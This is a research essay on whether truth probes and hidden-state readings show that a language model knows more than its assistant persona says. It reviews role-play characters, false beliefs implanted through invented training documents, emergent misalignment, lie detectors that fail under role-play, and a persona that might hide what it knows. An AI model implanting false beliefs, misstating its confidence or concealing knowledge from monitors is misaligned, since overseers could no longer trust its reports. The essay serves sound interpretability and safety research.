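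If the network had switched to Darwin's picture of the world, the probe's truth scores should also fall for modern truths that he would have rejected. Neither prompting nor light fine-tuning detectably lowered those scores. The prompted character asserts the old error and denies the modern truth, but the probe shows at most a weak rise in the old error's score.

### When training changes the reading

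Open Character Training lowered the probe's reading for modern truths that the character's era rejected, at least in Llama and with a refitted probe. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The size of the internal change is less certain than its sign, because the estimates are all positive but vary widely. For the characters' false beliefs, the difference at layer 56 is 0.20 with the refitted probe, 0.04 with the original model's probe, and 0.39 when the original probe keeps its direction but is rescaled using the trained network.

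The shift from emergent misalignment holds up better. For statements that deny atrocities, it was even larger with the original probe, at 0.48 instead of 0.29. The reading for plain factual errors barely changed (+0.01), so the probe had not started to rate everything as true. The amount of training doesn't explain the size of the shift either. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on about 7,000 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, the same number of examples as for the misaligned model. The truth reading rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model in the same test, and the Lovelace model stood by only 3% of its false claims.

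They hypothesize that role-play picks out a character the network already contains, while misalignment training changes how the network connects facts with harm and authority. The experiments don't test this directly.

A model's defense of a claim does not prove that the network represents it as true. The misaligned models also defended plain factual errors at high rates, although the truth reading for those errors had hardly changed. They seem to have become more likely to defend their claims in general. The characters from Open Character Training were more selective, defending 62% of the false beliefs that suited them and 13.5% of the matched falsehoods.

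In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to treat false claims as true. They used 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented a false claim as common knowledge, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training, a truth probe usually rated the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The model also used the claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and mostly kept to it through four rounds of argument with another model. The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science, such as a different law of gravity.

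A persuasive prompt also reversed the probe's classification of most claims, but the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. In the historical experiments, prompting barely changed the probe's reading. One likely reason is that those prompts described a person, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for the claim itself. Still, a truth probe can classify a claim that appears only in the prompt the same way as one that training has stored in the weights. Evidence that training has changed what the model represents as true must therefore show that the claim persists without the prompt and when challenged.

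Even then, the model may not represent the implanted claim exactly as it represents ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues fitted a second kind of probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. It identified most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible. But the probe may have detected traces of the invented documents' style, so its success doesn't prove that the network still represents the claims as false.

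### Readings that move with the conversation

Longer conversations can reverse a truth probe's reading without any training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B's hidden states at the word "Yes" or "No" in answers to simple factual questions. Telling the model that it was "opposite day", with two examples, made the probe rank false answers above true ones.

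That probe might only have tracked which answer the situation called for, so the researchers refitted it with opposite-day examples included, requiring it to separate true from false in both settings. Its readings still reversed during role-play. In one conversation, the model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras above true ones, while its readings on general science stayed much the same. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

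Replaying a conversation that someone else had written had a similar effect to having the model write it. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had almost no effect, so the role the assistant has been playing seems to matter more than the strange content. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed little, and the larger versions changed more.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the quick reversals as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model represents as true, which is reasonable, since the next speaker's turn can undo them. They tested only a few conversations. The chakra conversation is the better evidence, because there is no agreed answer to whether a language model is conscious. It shows that the conversation that shapes the character can also change a truth probe's reading, so the probe is not an independent check on what the character says.

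Another probe might still recover the assistant's usual answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing probes follow the default assistant or the active character. They used 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, with about 100 yes-or-no questions for each. They kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly. They count any departure from the assistant's usual answer as a lie, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason. By this definition the astronomer lies even when he believes what he says, so the test doesn't distinguish ignorance from concealment.

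Most of the eight earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B when every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true one with the assistant's. A probe could score well on this test by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others hardly changed.

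Many of these probes had learned to detect obedience to instructions rather than to track the assistant or the character, because the true answers in their training examples had usually been the obedient ones too. In a test where the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it, nearly all of the probes ranked the false answer higher. Some also tracked how probable an answer was in its context, and fewer tracked what the character privately believed.

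von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely, which separates truth from obedience. With both answers after the character's prompt, it had an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama. The hidden states therefore still distinguish the assistant's usual answer from the character's, at least for well-known facts in a single exchange. The new probe found fictional characters hardest, and nobody has tested it on the long conversations that reversed the readings in Gemma. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed the tests for obedience, probability and private belief almost perfectly, and still scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

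This also matters for the historical characters. A probe trained on bare factual statements, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, reached only 0.61 in the same test on the same Llama model, so a small change in such a probe's reading is weak evidence that the network's representation of truth stayed the same. The stronger evidence comes from the new probe's success and from how readily lightly trained characters gave up their false beliefs.

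A probe's reading can also drift when the assistant is not playing another character. *Not One Belief* describes a probe that was trained to tell right from wrong in a model's first answers to trivia questions, then applied unchanged as the user replied. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that remained wrong when the user asked again. On questions outside the probe's training set, its average score for such answers rose by 0.32. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, so the rise matched the answer the model kept, whether or not that answer was true.

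The model's behaviour gave a better warning. When the user offered it the option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of these persistent errors and 62% of the answers it had kept getting right. The rise in the probe's score also appeared in Llama 3 8B, but did not replicate on new questions in the four other models. The experiments didn't intervene on the hidden states, so they can't show that whatever the probe measures causes the model to keep its answer.

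### Characters that know too much

Information can also leak the other way, from the network into a character who shouldn't have it. Zhang (2026) studies this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model's character doesn't understand Spanish, but when a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse.

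The character might have guessed the hidden fact, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang takes the share of replies that mention the scene's own fact and subtracts the share that mention the twin's. If 75% of replies name the mirror or the warehouse and 5% name the twin's object or place, the leak is 70 percentage points. Across 11 open-weight models, the leak averaged 67 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech it couldn't hear.

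When Zhang asked the models out of character whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where the models answered correctly, the leak was 68 points. One character complained of not understanding a word and then named the parking lot that the speakers had mentioned.

The leak also changed what characters did. In four of the models, moving the hidden fact from one place to another made characters 49 to 63 points more likely to search the new place. By this test, the characters aren't ignorant, even if the scene presents them that way. They aren't concealing anything either, since they reveal what they shouldn't know because the predictor has the fact and fails to keep it out of the portrayal.

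One explanation is that fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader, so a network trained on stories learns to write as if everything were visible. Models that wrote the line as the scene's author leaked only about 6 points less than models that spoke as the character. But Zhang did not examine hidden states, so this explanation is still a guess.

Leading closed models did much better. Five of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, leaked at most 9 points in the main tests and still used information their characters were allowed to have. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when the scene only listed the character's languages, but 3 with more reasoning. Low leakage could depend on incidental details of the prompt. Changing the prompt's format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak for unheard speech from 0 to 21 points, and changing only the layout of the scene description raised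 it from 0 to 62 in the open-weight Gemma 4 31B.

The most reliable remedy was to remove the hidden fact from the prompt and leave only what the character could observe, which stopped the leak completely. Developers can do this for a conversation in Spanish, but not for what the network learned in training. A network playing a Darwin who has never heard of DNA therefore has to portray his ignorance in every line.

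## Whether the gap shows a predictor more capable than its persona

A network that plays Darwin has information about DNA that the character should lack. The assistant in a chat product might be a similar case, a character who knows less than the network that writes its lines. In the York reply, for example, a probe gave the wrong answer a 66.5% chance of being right, while the assistant said 85%. An argument from gaps like this to a more knowledgeable predictor needs four premises:

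1. Some reading of the model is more accurate than the persona's report.
2. The information in that reading is the model's own, and the person who took the reading didn't supply it.
3. The model uses the information, or could use it.
4. The information belongs to the predictor, and not to a persona that knows it and doesn't say it.

If these claims are all true, the predictor knows more than its persona reports. To conclude that it also has hidden abilities beyond those of any human, we must assume that the gap includes skill as well as facts and confidence.

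All four premises must be true of the same information, which is easy to miss because different experiments support different premises. Sarfati and colleagues found probes that ranked the GLM models' answers better than stated confidence did, but they didn't test whether the models use the information the probes read. Miao and Ungar found a direction in the hidden states that controls stated confidence, but a different direction predicts accuracy. Together, the two results don't show that any one signal is both accurate and used by the model.

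### A reading that beats the persona's words

The argument needs only one reading that does better than the persona, so a researcher who tries enough readings may find one by luck. Researchers usually try only one prompt for the persona. Sarfati and colleagues fitted probes to their forecasting model at 36 layers and seven stopping points, 252 combinations in all. Suppose that none of these probes really ranked answers better than the persona, but that chance moved each measured AUROC up or down, typically by 0.02. If these errors were independent, the best of the 252 would seem to lead by about 0.056. Neighbouring layers are very alike, so the real effect would be smaller.

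The persona's answers are also sometimes more accurate. Asking large models about grammar yields more accurate judgments than using their sentence probabilities, and GPT-4o described American opinion far better than its simulated respondents reproduced it.

Luck can't explain the best results, though. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better than every output score they tried, in all 12 combinations of model and question type. So a better reading exists for some models and questions. This doesn't show that one exists for an assistant's answers in general, and outsiders can't check the leading closed models.

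The most convincing evidence that the predictor is more capable than its persona would come from a test in which researchers choose in advance how to read the model's probabilities, then compare that reading with the persona's answers on ranking alone. The persona should get solved examples, time to reason and a choice of prompts. If the reading's advantage disappears under those conditions, the original gap came mostly from how researchers prompted the persona.

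### Information that the researcher supplies

To fit a probe, researchers usually need to know which answers are right. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that they can know this in a board game or a small invented world, but that it is much harder in realistic cases. In practice, researchers use settled facts.

A drawback of settled facts, described in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), is that many other properties coincide with truth on them, such as being accepted by scientists or being both true and easy to check online. If every true statement in the training set is also easy to check online, a probe for truth and a probe for "true and easy to check online" will score the same, however large the set is. The two probes will give different answers only on obscure or disputed questions, where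 a truth probe would be most useful.

In an earlier test, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to Azaria and Mitchell's statements, which contained no negations. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. It fell this far even when the probes were trained on other negated sentences.

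But labels can't account for all of a probe's accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues tested their probe on new facts, so the network must have supplied some link between, say, a book's title and its author. From the labels, the probe learns a rule for combining what the network encodes. Its accuracy can depend heavily on that rule, as it may have in the estimates of economic statistics. In such cases, the network encodes the relevant information, but the probe derives the answer from it.

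A probe would be good evidence of the model's own knowledge if it worked on subjects unrelated to the one it was fitted on, gave opposite verdicts on a statement and its denial, and picked right answers that nobody knew when researchers fitted it. News forecasts allow this last test because the answers become known later. Sarfati and colleagues' probe predicted which forecasts would be right, but it ranked them no better than the persona's stated confidence did. The premise that the predictor is more capable than its persona would be doubtful if another network's hidden states, or the text of the question alone, usually predicted a model's errors just as well. *Masked by Consensus* came close to finding this, reporting only a small advantage for a model's own hidden states on some factual questions.

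### Information that makes a difference to the output

Suppose one layer of a network produces two numbers, *a* and *b*. The next layer computes the answer from *a* alone, but *b* tends to be high when the answer is right. A probe that reads *b* will predict correctness well, even though changing *b* would not affect what the model writes.

Chalmers describes two principles that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. One is based on the information the state carries, meaning what it correlates with in the world, and the other on what the system does with the state. A probe that only reads hidden states can satisfy the first principle, but to satisfy the second, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes in a way that makes sense.

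His example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. They fitted a probe to detect whether, say, a black piece was on square e4. When they altered the hidden states to correspond to a white piece there instead, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. This is much better evidence that the network has a model of the board than the probe's accuracy alone.

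An intervention can also succeed without showing much. Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model would then advise someone to fly to Rome to see it. But Chalmers points out that such edits are fragile. When prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edit changed only some of the outputs that a belief about the tower should affect.

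*Inference-Time Intervention* comes closest to showing that a model uses an accurate truth signal, because shifting Alpaca's hidden states in the truthful direction made its answers much more truthful. Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 give the argument less support, because a simple probe found no additional information in the hidden states about whether the answer was right.

The words "or could use it" make the premise much weaker. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to state something close to the probe's score, but the model could have stated it before training only in the sense that a student who passes an exam after taking a course could have passed without the course. A model that needs further training to state the score may have learned something new from that training. If a different prompt is enough, the model already had the information, but then a persona can state it and the gap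 is between two prompts.

Information can also affect what a model does without appearing in anything the persona says. In *Not One Belief*, for example, when Qwen2.5-7B was given the option to abstain, it did so on most of the wrong answers it had been repeating, and more often than on its right ones. If researchers found the signal behind those abstentions and changing it changed the abstentions too, that would be evidence that the model uses information the persona doesn't report. If erasing the signal had no effect on answers, abstentions or later reasoning, the probe would have found something like *b*.

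### When a model believes something

The conclusion that the predictor *knows* more depends on a language model being able to know things. Some people doubt that it can know or believe anything, on the grounds that it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution, for example, favoured people who left descendants, and people ended up tracking the truth about some things because that helped them do so.

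Paying people for accuracy can reveal how strongly they believe an answer. Someone who reports confidence *x* receives $1 − (1 − *x*)² if the answer is right and $1 − *x*² if it is wrong. If they believe the answer has probability *p*, their expected payment is highest when they report *x* = *p*, and any other report lowers it by (*x* − *p*)² dollars. A person who believed York had a 66.5% chance and reported 85% would expect to lose about 3.4 cents. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this won't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Developers can build the same score into training, but that changes the network whose beliefs they wanted to measure.

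For this reason, they suggest looking inside the network for something that works like a belief. They propose four criteria for identifying one, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | An earlier result that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The reading is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Truth probes on simple statements about cities were almost perfect in Llama 3.1 8B |
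| Coherence | A denial gets the opposite verdict, and a paraphrase gets the same one | In some early layers, the same probes ranked negated statements backwards |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | Probes carried over less well to statements that take more steps to check |
| Use | The model relies on the reading to decide what to write | Shifting truth directions made Alpaca's answers more truthful |

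Each criterion is weak on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein note, for example, that "true" and "believed by most Westerners" can both give coherent sets of verdicts. Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. If a network tracks truth differently in different subjects, they would say it has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

Chalmers puts more weight on stable behaviour. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, that suggests a false belief, but if its answer changes with the prompt, it seems to make different judgements at different times. So if Qwen3-14B answers York to every wording of the question, it is fair to say that it believes York is right, even if a probe indicates otherwise. If it answers Glasgow half the time, there may be no settled belief for the persona to misreport. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs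 Behavior* also holds that looking inside a model can't replace behavioural evidence.

Whether a network represents facts that its assistant leaves out depends on what "represents" means. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature, and in that sense the network surely does. Herrmann and Levinstein's sense is more demanding, and no probe in the earlier experiments has met all four of their criteria while also outperforming the persona's report.

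### Whether the persona knows and doesn't say

Accurate information that the model uses might still belong to the assistant. An assistant that can tell York is doubtful but still says 85% has a character flaw. That is a reason to train it differently, but it doesn't show that anything behind the assistant knows more than the assistant does.

An example from Anthropic shows how hard these cases are to separate. Suppose a network has learned to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In both cases, the user would read the same denial, and a truth probe might find the results of the Games in the network.

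One could follow up with a question about an election in 2023, which Alice can answer but Bob can't. But if the network switches back to Alice for the new question, this test fails too.

What counts as the predictor's knowledge also depends on what a persona is, which researchers explain in several ways. Dung and Thormann (2026) observe that researchers use "roleplay" in many, possibly contradictory, ways.

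*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model, together with the program that samples from it, as a simulator that can produce endless characters. The paper says the simulator is in one sense far more powerful than its characters, because its capacity is at least the sum of theirs. It says the simulator is in another sense much weaker, because a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, not even simulated ones.

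They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When a chat model says it has thought of an object, it usually hasn't chosen one. It just keeps its answers consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. On this account, nobody behind the character has a secret object in mind, and the base model has no "true authentic voice". The predictor can be more capable than the persona, but it is a mistake to say it *believes* anything the persona conceals.

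Shanahan and colleagues credit this picture to the pseudonymous writer janus, whose idea of language models as "simulators" distinguishes a character from the rule that produces it. A good predictor can portray both foolish and clever people, so a persona's performance sets a lower limit on the predictor's ability but no upper limit. But this doesn't show that the assistant in particular performs below the predictor's level. If a network's training text ends before the 2022 football World Cup, the assistant may say that France are the champions because the predictor has no better answer.

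**The persona selection model.** Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic agree that a base model learns to play many characters, and add that post-training refines one of them, the assistant, whose traits then explain much of how a chat product behaves. They compare the assistant's errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may believe the claim too. The assistant's overconfidence could arise either way. If people usually write helpful experts as confident, a network might portray a confident assistant while its hidden states encode doubt. But when a chat model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks et al. think the network itself probably lacks the right count, which would make it no more accurate than its persona.

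How much the persona explains is an open question for them. They describe several pictures, which have different implications for what a gap would mean:

| Picture | What lies behind the assistant | Could the assistant say less than the network knows? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature in a mask) | A network with goals of its own | Yes, because the network has its own reasons to hold something back |
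| Router | A simple mechanism that selects a persona | Yes, if it selects a persona that lacks the information |
| Operating system | A neutral engine without goals | Yes, but only as a feature of the character or a failure of the simulation |
| Actor | Another persona that plays the assistant | Yes, if that persona distorts the part |
| Author or story | An implied author or a plot | Yes, if the story calls for it |

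Every picture in the table allows for a gap, so finding one doesn't tell us which picture is right.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows how far post-training can blend the persona and the predictor. In it, a user's message offers one task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it strongly dislikes, and says that a coin flip will decide between them. The message breaks off just before the result. The network continued it with the preferred task's side of the coin 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of this test, the base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

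The network was predicting the user's words, not the assistant's, and a good predictor would not favour either side of a coin. Anthropic says several of the pictures can explain this result. For the argument about hidden knowledge, it means that a chat model's predictions are not an independent check on its persona, because post-training can affect the predictions as well as the persona's words.

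*Fictionalism about Personas* compares three positions. Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that personas are fictional characters the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism about the assistant and recommends that researchers separate a model's properties from those of its characters. On this view, the 85% belongs to a character and the probe's 66.5% to the network, so the gap isn't a disagreement between two minds. The 85% can still mislead users, who read it as an estimate rather than a line of dialogue.

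**Realism about characters.** *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters have minds and that their psychology continues through a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues more narrowly that some personas, including the assistant, have stable beliefs and traits, and that dedicated mechanisms in the network support these. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If any of these views is right, an assistant could withhold information it has, as a person can.

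The assistant may not be like Darwin at all. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes Chalmers as saying that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Lindsey asks in response whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines also realizes Kennedy. The post replies that the assistant is a far more accurate description of the system that produces it than Kennedy is. A Kennedy who can write in every common programming language has good reason to doubt that he is Kennedy, but an AI assistant with users and a Python interpreter finds the world much as it expects.

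When a language model plays Darwin, the historical record limits what the character can know. The assistant persona has no such record, and only the way developers train and describe it determines what it doesn't know. So when the network has a fact that the assistant leaves out, we can't use history to settle whether the assistant lacks that fact.

On the plainest account, a network's token probabilities, its persona's words and the directions in its hidden states are all imperfect products of one system. Training shapes each differently, and each is good at some things. This is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's idea of a network that tracks truth piecemeal. It also fits cases where the persona's words are more accurate than the probabilities, which are hard to explain for anyone who thinks the predictor is better informed than the persona.

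A defender could reply that the predictor produces the persona's words, so anything the persona does better also counts as the predictor's ability. This is true in Shanahan and colleagues' sense of capacity. But it makes the predictor at least as capable as its persona by definition, so the gaps are no longer evidence of that. The argument is interesting only if the predictor has an ability that its persona lacks.

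Researchers could test this by looking for the same information in the base model, before post-training has shaped the assistant, and by checking whether it stays readable whichever character is speaking. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained passed a test of the second kind on well-known facts, which supports attributing the information to the predictor. If the information appeared only after post-training, only in the assistant's turns, and guided the assistant's choices, it would be more natural to say that the assistant knows it but doesn't report it. Sturgeon and colleagues' results complicate this, because deeper training seems to have changed what the network represents as true as well as what the character says.

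### From facts to skill

The best-known argument that a predictor might have skills far beyond those of its personas is based on the training task, not on any measured gap. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a computer can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes in almost no time. A network predicting that line from left to right has to work out the primes from their product, which is far harder. Similarly, to predict the results section of a scientific paper, a network has to forecast the outcome of an experiment that the researchers only had to carry out.

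To predict exactly which error a chess player will make, it may help a network to find the best move and predict that the player will miss it. When such a network plays the part of this player, it will make the player's errors without being as weak as the player. So abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the training text could help to predict it.

That much is right, but it only shows how good a predictor could be. If you played rock-paper-scissors and saw your opponent's move beforehand in an unbreakable code, perfect play would require breaking the code, which is harder than most research mathematics. But a program that wins a third of its games is just guessing, however hard perfect play would be. Similarly, we can learn little about a network that is far from perfect from the difficulty of perfect prediction.

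Training also puts little pressure on a network to learn skills it rarely needs. Suppose predicting one token in a million requires factoring a large number, and doing so would reduce the loss on that token by 10. The average loss would fall by only 0.00001, which is less than it would fall if the network got slightly better at predicting ordinary prose.

A more interesting reply concerns where a network does its best thinking. It might think *in order to* predict what a person would write, in which case it uses most of its skill before producing the words, and that skill need not show in them. Or it might think *by way of* predicting what a person would write, having learned the useful steps that people put on paper. Its best work would then appear when it writes out human-like reasoning, and little of its skill would be hidden. A network could do some of both.

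One test compares a model's direct forecast of a news event with its forecast after reasoning like a person. If reasoning helps a lot, much of the forecasting ability depends on the imitated reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on their larger forecasting model, and reasoning hardly improved its accuracy. For that model, most of the forecasting seems to happen before any reasoning appears in the text. But the persona also gave the immediate forecast as an answer, so that forecast wasn't hidden.

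Recalling facts depends more on the written steps, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recalled many more facts with reasoning than without it. But some of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the steps.

A common view among developers is that post-training mostly draws out abilities a base model already has. For example, a base model trained on good and bad code can write both, but often writes bad code because it is more probable. If this view is right, base models regularly have skills that their personas don't show before post-training. Anthropic cites conflicting results on this view. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their training text, which suggests that post-training adds little. But Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn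 the skill from scratch.

Predicting text is one skill that the predictor plainly has and the persona lacks. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, but Song and colleagues found no sign that a model's answers draw on its own sentence probabilities. This advantage falls far short of a hidden ability to cure diseases or prove theorems.

### What a calibration gap says about skill

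Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and gets 30 right. The persona always says it is 90% sure, and a reading of the hidden states always gives 30%. The reading is perfectly calibrated and the persona is overconfident by 60 points, but the reading doesn't provide any more right answers. Even a reading that identified exactly which 70 answers were wrong wouldn't provide the correct ones.

Better confidence estimates lead to better answers only if someone uses them to choose among candidate answers and at least one candidate is correct. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among 1,000 samples, the chosen answers were correct only slightly more often than the model's usual answers, and the probe often failed to pick a correct answer that was among the samples.

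Calibration and ability can move in opposite directions. Post-training made GPT-4 worse calibrated but more truthful, so someone judging ability by calibration would have wrongly picked the base model as the better source of true answers.

Except for forecasts, researchers measured these gaps on questions whose answers people already knew, because they needed an answer key for grading. Any extra knowledge they found in the model's probabilities was therefore something that some human could have told them. It may exceed what the persona says and what most people know without showing any ability that humans lack.

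A persona can also show ability above human level openly. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. An assistant persona can therefore openly help produce results beyond all earlier human work, but this doesn't show whether the network could do better still.

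Evidence that the predictor is more capable than its persona would have to look quite different from a calibration gap. Researchers might, for instance, use a base model's probabilities or a probe to rate proposed solutions to an open problem. The case would be strong if the ratings consistently favored solutions that the assistant rejected under every reasonable prompt, even after long reasoning, and later proofs or experiments confirmed those solutions. The case would weaken if probabilities and probes kept falling behind the assistant's written reasoning as problems got harder, or if new skills appeared only after long reinforcement learning.
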